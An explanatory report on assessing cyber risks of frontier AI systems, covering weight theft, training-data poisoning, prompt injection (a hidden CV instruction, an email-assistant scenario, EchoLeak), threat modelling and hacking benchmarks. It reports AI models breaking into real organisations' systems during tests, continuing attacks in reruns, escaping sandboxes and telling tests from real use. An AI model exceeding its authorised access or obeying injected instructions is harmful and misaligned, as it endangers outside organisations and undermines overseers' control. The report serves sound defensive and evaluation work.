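# Cybersecurity risk assessment for advanced AI systems, and the policies used to secure them

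## What are the cybersecurity risks of an advanced AI system?

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computer systems, and the information they hold, from people who would steal, alter or disable them. Companies that develop advanced AI have valuable software and data to protect, as many other companies do. They also face a newer problem, which is that some AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. A cybersecurity risk assessment for an AI system therefore has to cover threats to the system from outsiders and staff, as well as harm the system might do to others, with or without a criminal directing it.

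The most capable general-purpose models of their time go by the name of frontier models. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are examples.

### From training to release

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes mistakes, so nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

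A model by itself only produces outputs. Developers turn it into a usable system by adding software, such as a chat window or a connection to the web. If the added software lets the model use tools and take a series of actions on its own, the result is an agent. Developers also add safeguards to limit harmful use. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account.

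Developers begin work on a new model by collecting and cleaning data. They then train it for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and train it further for particular kinds of work. Often the developer's own staff use the model next, which is called internal deployment. The company may then give limited access to selected outsiders. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give security specialists access to strong models so that they can find and fix weaknesses sooner, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Public release comes last. The company usually keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Some developers instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall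 it afterwards.

The risks and the protections against them change as an AI system moves from research to internal deployment to external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, pairs each stage with a main defence. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors the model closely. Once outsiders have access, it focuses on preventing misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

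Internal deployment should count as a separate stage, because testing a model before its public release may still come too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

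### Attacks on the system

Theft of the weights does the most lasting damage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but its weights are files that a thief can copy. The thief can then run the model where the developer cannot monitor it and train it to stop refusing requests. RAND, an American research institute, grades a developer's defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker they can withstand.

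A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Many uses of the method are legitimate, but Meserole warned that industrial-scale distillation that violates the provider's terms transfers the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards.

Tampering means secretly interfering with a model's development to influence its later behaviour. An attacker might plant material in the training data or insert hidden code into the system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists the planting of training data as a danger for language models. Developers cannot read a model's weights the way a reviewer reads a program, so a corrupted model may be hard to tell from a sound one.

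Prompt injection doesn't require access to the developer's computers. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will process, and the system follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the tool to approve it, and the tool follows that instruction instead of judging the CV.

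Insiders already have access, so an employee or contractor could copy weights, alter training data or switch off a safeguard without having to break in. An assessment built around outside hackers will miss these people. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, issued in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the related example of a server that goes offline, where the cause may be an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's honest mistake or a power failure.

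### Attacks by the system, or through it

The simplest risk is that attackers use a model as a hacking tool. Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents throughout their operations, from scouting a target to stealing its data. Less skilled criminals had also profited, partly by developing and selling ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) written with AI. For a developer, the important measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with other available tools. Withholding the model does not protect anyone if a free program works equally well.

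A criminal may first have to get past the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in prompt injection the attacker is whoever wrote the email or web page that the model reads, and the user is often the victim.

An AI agent can also break into a system without a criminal directing it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

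Security specialists considered such harm long before these models existed. The 2012 guide tells organisations to consider threats "directed through" them against others, as well as threats to themselves. NIST is now drafting more specific guidance, the *Cyber SI Profile* (the page writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft has "AI"), which separates the security of AI systems from attacks that AI makes possible. It also treats AI-enabled defence separately, since defenders take on new risks when they rely on these tools.

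In practice, an attack on an AI system often leads to attacks that use it. Someone who steals the weights of a model that is good at hacking can then use the model to attack others. A company that assessed the theft only as a loss of its own property would badly underestimate the harm.

### Assessing one risk: the email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, searches internal files and drafts or sends replies. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to find confidential documents and pass them on. The table applies the basic terms of risk assessment, adapted from NIST's guide, to this case.

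| Term | Meaning | In the email case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | Anything the organisation values, including its reputation | The confidential mail and files that the assistant can open |
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could do harm through a computer system | A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker could exploit | The assistant may treat text in a message as an order |
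| Likelihood | The chance, over a stated period, that someone tries the attack and that it does harm | How often hostile messages arrive, and how often the assistant acts on one |
| Impact | The size of the harm | What gets out, and what that costs the company and the people concerned |
| Risk | Likelihood and impact taken together | How much the company stands to lose, and how probably |

To fill in the right-hand column, the company needs a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which route they might take. NIST similarly bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. Its guide does not prescribe a formula for combining likelihood with impact.

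A small failure rate per message can add up to a substantial risk over a year. Suppose an assistant receives 200 hostile messages in a year and acts on one in a thousand. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the assistant acts on one in a hundred, the chance rises to about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who fails can reword the message and try again. A low failure rate on a fixed set of test messages therefore probably understates the danger.

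The company can make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, for instance by marking that text. David C puts more weight on limiting the impact, through fixed rules that hold however badly the model is fooled. One such rule is that an assistant processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. Meserole recommends a similar check for the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent can see private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. This combination increases the danger to the data, and the email assistant has all three features by design. If it needed a person's approval to send anything, the hidden instructions might still fool it, but the documents would be much less likely to leak. The assistant would also be less convenient, as is the case with most measures of this kind.

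Some risk remains after every measure has been taken, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) studies a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider extract data by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), the research group Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and a fix was in place by June. Willison had already seen the same kind of attack in about a dozen products, so fixing Copilot did not remove the general weakness.

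An assessment like this one also goes out of date, because attackers adapt to defences and the company may connect the assistant to new tools. NIST cautions that assessments are often not "precise instruments of measurement" and that they are valid only for a limited time. They are mainly useful for setting priorities. Ron Ross, who co-wrote the NIST guide, said when it was published that no organisation can protect everything to the highest degree, and that an assessment shows managers where to direct their attention.

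### What ordinary software security leaves uncovered

Much of established cybersecurity practice applies to advanced AI systems. Model weights are files on servers, so the usual file access controls apply to them. Established practice is less suited to risks from the model's behaviour.

David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and on a badly built website an attacker can type a database command into an ordinary form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to give priority to the real instructions,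 but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely.

A general-purpose model also has no full specification to test against. A tester can check an accounting program against the correct answer for each set of books, but nobody can list the correct response to everything people might ask a model, and an attacker can phrase one request in endless ways. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of correct behavior for a model than for an accounting program. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which further complicates testing.

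A model's behaviour also varies between runs, even when the input is the same. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most runs. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. Meserole observes that traditional security was not designed for probabilistic failures, and that fixed controls work better on an agent's tools and the environment it runs in.

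The last gap concerns the product itself. AI developers now have to ask whether their product might break into another company, which a bank's security staff do not have to ask about payroll software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August 2026 preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. A developer in that position has to guard against its product while testing it, and a flaw in the test environment can put outsiders at risk.

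### Tests, policies and legal duties

"Critical" in that announcement is a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger protection. Testing is used to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, company policy sets out what the developer does next, and the law determines whether anyone can compel the developer to do it. Public discussion often confuses these questions, so "the company tests its models" sounds like a guarantee that a dangerous model would not be released.

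Some tests measure what a model can do. In red teaming, authorised people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses. Government testers include the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that some reports from November 2026 call CAISSI. Test results lead to action only once someone has decided what should follow from them.

Developers set out those decisions in a safety framework, a published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding what protection they require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company writes its own framework and can change it, but it cannot drop a legal duty imposed by a legislature or regulator.

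OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is company policy and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because models behave in new and unexpected ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard to argue about them as rigorously as about an aircraft.

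## How do developers work out who might attack and what harm could follow?

Before a developer can call a model too dangerous to release, it has to decide which attackers it is worried about. Help that saves a beginner months of study might save a professional only an afternoon, and a gang that wants money quickly has different uses for a model than a spy agency that can wait years. The company with the email assistant needed a threat model for its own mail, but the developer of a frontier model needs one that covers anybody who might get hold of the model.

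### From past attacks to a list of tests

The large developers set out a common method in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published on 13 February 2026, which draws on discussions among experts at the member firms. The paper mixes descriptions of what companies do with recommendations, and reports that "several" firms include threat modelling in their risk management. It is therefore better evidence of what the industry considers good method than of how carefully firms follow it.

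Developers usually start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They also look for historical precedents, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests two. The Morris Worm of 1988 was a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet. NotPetya, in 2017, was destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In both cases, much of the damage came from the program spreading by itself, which an analyst who pictures one attacker and one victim would miss.

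Developers also survey outside experts and hold workshops that bring AI researchers together with security specialists. They use the results to write scenarios, each describing the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Developers should also record their assumptions, including the skills and tools an attacker needs beforehand and the kinds of attack they have left out.

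Most threat models borrow the stages of an attack from ordinary cybersecurity. The Cyber Kill Chain, devised by the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: the attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a foothold, controls it remotely and finally pursues their goal. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real incidents, is more detailed and has 14 categories.

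After laying out the stages of an attack, the developer looks for bottlenecks, which are stages that slow attackers down and where a model might help them. The developer uses these to choose what to test. If a scenario depends on finding a previously unknown flaw, the developer needs to test whether the model can find such flaws, since a good score for writing deceptive emails is little evidence of that ability. The developer also uses the analysis to decide where to train refusals or monitor more closely. The developer then updates the threat model with new incidents and test results, because attackers keep finding uses for AI that people did not predict in workshops.

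The members' published thresholds mostly describe two scenarios. In one, a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, a model carries out a whole attack without human help. There is no agreed definition of "significantly", so each company uses its own judgement. It is also unclear how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group planning a very large attack.

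The thresholds mostly leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although these could do the most harm. The Frontier Model Forum offers two possible reasons: such groups may gain less from AI at first, and they may be more mindful of international norms. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the testimony about state-linked attackers that Meserole gave on the Forum's behalf.

### Describing the attacker

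Testers have to guess a lot about an attacker described only as a "low-skilled actor." *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers as of April 2026. Amazon described a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Magic, a smaller developer, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind described well-resourced state actors. Five of the 12, including Anthropic, didn't describe a cyber attacker. Companies may keep fuller descriptions private, but then outsiders can't tell whether two developers who report the same result were considering the same kind of attacker.

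Zhang's remedy is a form with six attributes to fill in before testing begins. It comes from a master's project at Tsinghua University, posted online in August 2026, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as well as hacking. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models, who have to think about attackers before release because they cannot watch for misuse afterwards. The last column of the table gives one of Zhang's examples, a criminal group of five people who want money quickly.

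| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The criminal group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Achieves what the field thought impossible | Builds tools and workflows around models |
| Prior knowledge of hacking | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | One person or a handful sharing all the work | An institution of 100 or more | A few people under informal leadership |
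| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large, permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Six months or more | A day to a week |

The attacker's profile affects what developers test. For a group that uses AI well but knows less about hacking, Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and fills gaps in the group's knowledge. The test also depends on the attacker's money and time. An attacker with a large budget can let the model try a task a hundred times, so a test that allows five tries will understate what that attacker could do.

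The evidence behind the tiers is weaker than the table suggests. The money tiers rest largely on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. The time tiers combine how long terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, which Zhang acknowledges are different things. Even the worked example is hard to classify. Zhang describes the group's skill with AI as "intermediate" and its infrastructure as rented, yet places it in the "Advanced" tier for skill and in a tier for attacker-owned infrastructure. If the form's designer can hesitate between neighbouring tiers, two companies filling it in separately probably will too. The form would still expose disagreements that a phrase like "moderately skilled" hides.

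### Which stage does AI make cheaper?

Besides profiling the attacker, a developer has to know where in an attack a model would matter. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the need for skilled labour and time has limited complex attacks to a few well-funded groups, and that the main danger of AI is that it could drastically cut the cost of the expensive stages. For example, an expert can take months to find an unknown flaw in widely used software. If a model did much of that work, many more people could afford the attack.

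The team began with more than 12,000 real cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and spanning more than 20 countries. Many of the examples it lists are mundane, such as looking up published flaws, fixing scripts or making fraudulent emails more persuasive. From these cases and records of other attacks, the team chose seven common types:

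- phishing (deceptive messages)
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection
- attacks through previously unknown flaws, called zero-days
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A developer could reassess the same attacks for each new model to see which stages were taking fewer resources. To choose which stages to test, they looked for the most resource-intensive ones, using timelines of past break-ins from the security firm Mandiant and expert estimates of the relative resources each stage took in historical cases. Their proposed measures include how long a task takes with and without AI, how often the AI succeeds, how much skill the user still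 needs, and how easily the attacker can repeat the task against other targets.

This approach is more practical than a single score for hacking ability because defenders can use it to decide where to spend money. The team concluded that existing tests focused on exploiting flaws and neglected other stages where AI might help attackers, including studying a target and staying hidden after a break-in. A developer relying on the usual tests could have missed a fall in attackers' costs at those stages.

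The evidence has gaps. Part of the collection records how known hacking groups used Gemini, Google's own model, but Google cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines. The published results are mostly success rates on 50 challenges, of which an early-2025 Gemini model solved 11. The team inferred attackers' possible savings from those rates and did not measure hours or dollars saved.

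### Putting a figure on the harm

Neither a threshold nor a map of bottlenecks gives the size of the expected harm, and without that a developer can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply a figure. The team, led from the research organisation SaferAI, built models of nine scenarios. They run from an amateur with up to $1,000 who diverts a small firm's invoice payments to espionage by a leading state agency. Each model uses the same formula:

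Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, because in the risk model a failure at any step ends the attack.

In the published ransomware example, criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand payment. The figures in the table are for attackers who get no real help from AI.

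| Factor | Most likely value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 10 groups | An assumed 700 ransomware crews, narrowed down by size, choice of victim and method |
| Attempts | 200 per group per year | A compromise between three estimates: 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine uncertain steps, each with a chance between 50% and 90% |
| Damage | About $0.8 million | $165,000 in expected ransom and $650,000 in recovery costs |

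The probabilities of success at the nine steps multiply to 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064. The ten groups together make 2,000 attempts a year, of which 128 succeed. At $0.8 million per successful attempt, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

AI enters the formula through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an attacker's AI could do a given task and every easier one. The experts were then asked to estimate how many groups would attack, how often, how likely they would be to succeed at each step, and how much damage they would do. In the paper's notation, P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B) is the probability of completing step i, given success at the previous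 step and a benchmark level B.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. To combine the results, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values together. This produced a range of possible losses instead of a single number.

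Making fifty estimates per expert took so long that the human panel covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario as a check. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the rise in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

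Even the simulated experts' modest changes add up. With the best AI of October 2025, they put the most likely chance of gaining a first foothold at 66%, up from 60%, and of running malicious code at 61%, up from 50%. Multiplying their most likely values for all nine steps gives about an 11% chance of success, up from 6.4%. This is only a rough illustration. The team warns that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, so it ran simulations instead.

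Estimated risk rose above the no-AI level in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the amateur diverting invoices. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how they stated their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI systems in those estimates are also more than a year old. The team made a second set of estimates for an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, and those are probably closer to the current situation.

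### How much can the estimates bear?

The ransomware figure is less certain than it looks. There could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. Criminals don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks, so the team relied heavily on surveys and security firms' reports, which often disagree. One firm's figure for the average ransom payment was about four times another's.

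The team checked its result against outside data. Scaling the ransoms in its example up to all ransomware crews gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up about four-fifths of the damage in the example.

Expert judgement has its own problems. One panellist gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer however hard the task was. The experts also disagreed more about the number and size of attacks as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models.

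Murray and colleagues accept most of this and reply that the alternatives are worse or unavailable. A controlled experiment could compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to attack real espionage targets, and an experiment can only measure models that already exist. The nuclear industry also uses structured expert judgement where data is scarce. Publishing a number for each factor lets critics identify exactly which one they reject, which they can't do when given only a verdict of "high risk". Murray and colleagues suggest filling gaps in the data with private records like those available to Google.

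That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but a weaker reason to set a release threshold by them. The method has two weaknesses that matter especially for the worst cases. First, rare catastrophes can account for much of the expected damage, and the team concedes that experts find them hard to judge when asked for an average and a range. The calculation therefore handles events like NotPetya least well, although threat modelling often starts with them. Second, the method can miss new kinds of attack. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and no multiplier for AI will raise it.

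All nine scenarios involve people who set out to do harm. A formula that starts with the number of attackers leaves out incidents like Anthropic's, in which the models broke in by themselves, so developers need to assess such incidents separately.

### Defenders have AI too

Software owners can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws, and then fix them. Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt it faster, and they say their risk models could easily be extended to include it. Leaving it out makes a large difference. For example, if AI doubled the number of attempts while better defences halved the chance of success, the expected loss wouldn't change. The published figures are best read as estimates of what would happen if defences didn't improve.

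Some evidence suggests that defenders may lag. The team cites figures from UK agencies which suggest that criminals often have a working attack within a week of a software fix's release, while about 10% of devices may still lack the fix four months later. AI may shorten the time needed to write a fix, but someone at each firm must still install it. Zhang adds that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that most need protecting, and points to early polling in which experts leaned towards a short-term advantage for attackers. That polling is again expert opinion, and it dates from 2025.

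In the ransomware example, an attacker who gets in still has further steps to complete, and a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them, which is why about 94% of attempts fail. This shows the limits of a common argument, which Zhang also repeats, that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard every way in. Attackers make up for their low success rate by making many attempts, and AI could help them make more.

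Some companies set thresholds that depend on whether attackers can outpace defenders. One of Meta's, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, concerns a model that can find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Whether a model meets this threshold depends partly on how fast defenders work, so the answer could change even if the model doesn't. Developers can help defenders work faster by giving security specialists early access to models, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Developers of open-weight models can offer the same head start, but only until they release the weights.

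## How do developers measure a model's ability to hack?

Once developers have used a threat model to identify the parts of an attack that matter, they need to test whether an AI model can carry them out. The easiest test to run is a set of written questions, and the most demanding compares people who have the model with people who don't. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it.

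In nearly all of these tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers stopped it too early or gave it poor tools.

### Questions and puzzles

The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, at first by asking the models questions in a chat window. Written questions are quick to ask and easy to mark, and they can show whether a model knows what a beginner would otherwise have to learn. But much of that knowledge is in textbooks, and a model that can describe an attack may still be unable to carry one out.

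AISI then used capture-the-flag puzzles. Testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Marking is simple because the model either has the flag or doesn't. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, solved them 73% of the time. That score is now out of date, since Anthropic has released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in the eight months since publication.

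Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. People also post solutions to public puzzles online, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the puzzles in Cybench to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. Models quickly solved the easy and medium-difficulty puzzles but consistently failed the ones that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. Later tests suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome this weakness.

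### Flaws in real software

A harder test uses programs that people rely on. It can cover both finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both skills, but most public benchmarks mainly measure exploit writing.

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability. Anthropic therefore had the model search for unknown flaws and build exploits for them. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so success is convincing evidence of skill. But these results are hard to compare between models, which may have found different flaws in different programs. Academic researchers soon produced two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which give every model the same tasks.

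Some of the largest published figures are for GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI released to approved security specialists on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the results:

- **Linux:** The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 exploits with the same supporting software.
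- **ExploitGym:** Given a specified flaw to exploit, the model succeeded 48.5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous specialist model, scored 32.1%.
- **Firefox:** The model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classed as high severity. Mozilla began fixing them soon after it received the reports.

The first two results are about exploiting flaws, and the third is about finding them. The Firefox result is especially persuasive because the software's owner judged how serious the flaws were.

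Anthropic runs similar tests on its general-purpose models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 covers five: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, a test based on the Firefox browser, and another based on OSS-Fuzz, a project for testing open-source programs. The company didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes any cyber skill it has to general improvement. Developers therefore need to run these tests even on models built for office work.

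Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of these tests. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was even better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Tests on single programs don't cover the rest of an attack, such as reaching the vulnerable machine and avoiding discovery.

### Simulated company networks

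To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, developers and governments build cyber ranges, isolated networks that imitate a real organisation's. AISI has published results from two simulated company networks, The Last Ones in April 2026 and Zero Energy in December. The table combines AISI's findings with details from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
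| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A small, weakly defended company network | The network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research |
| Way in | A 32-step attack that AISI laid out in advance | No deliberately planted route |
| Defences | No defensive software or active defenders | Stronger security controls, but no security team on duty |
| Best result | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 |
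| Other models | Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol finished none |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 30% rate would be dangerous, because an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, which is stronger evidence and suggests a true rate above about 78% on that network.

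The newer result also removes an important doubt about The Last Ones, where AISI had built a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models, without human help, found routes that the testers had not built. The models tested their own hypotheses and wrote their own tools, doing security research that AISI described as novel and experimental. Liu and colleagues had found this kind of persistence missing in earlier models.

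GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168, so someone in Zhang's lowest budget tier (under $1,000) could pay for up to five median runs. They would also need access to the model without its safeguards, which AISI had turned off.

Both networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. AISI said that a model in the April tests was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy is smaller than a typical corporate network, and nobody was monitoring it. Neither result shows how often a model would succeed against staff who noticed the attack and responded. AISI wrote in April that it planned test networks with active monitoring and real-time response.

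Zero Energy also had no internet connection. This keeps a test contained, but the results may understate what a model can do, because the model lacks resources that a real attacker would have. AISI used to leave internet access on in its cyber tests. It stopped doing so by default after Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

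A failure on a range can also be misleading. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's PACEbench uses many smaller environments instead of one large network. Liu and colleagues expanded it to 32 environments in four scenarios to test whether a model can complete every stage of an attack, and how it adapts to complicated surroundings and active countermeasures. When the laboratory introduced the benchmark in 2025, none of the seven models it tested could get past the defences. That result is old, and the Zero Energy runs suggest that it would be unsafe to assume today's models would also fail.

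Many small environments help a tester find which condition stops a model. A single large network is better for testing whether the model can sustain a long attack. Neither setup includes the ordinary staff whom attackers often deceive to get in.

### Trials with people

None of the tests so far measures uplift directly, because they leave out the human attacker. To measure it, testers could randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same hacking task on an isolated system, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups in success or time taken. The volunteers should match the attacker in the threat model, since a result for computer science students may not hold for a professional gang.

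Such trials need many people. If 20% of beginners succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, testers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Finding 160 suitable volunteers who are available for several days is slow, and a newer model may be out before the trial ends.

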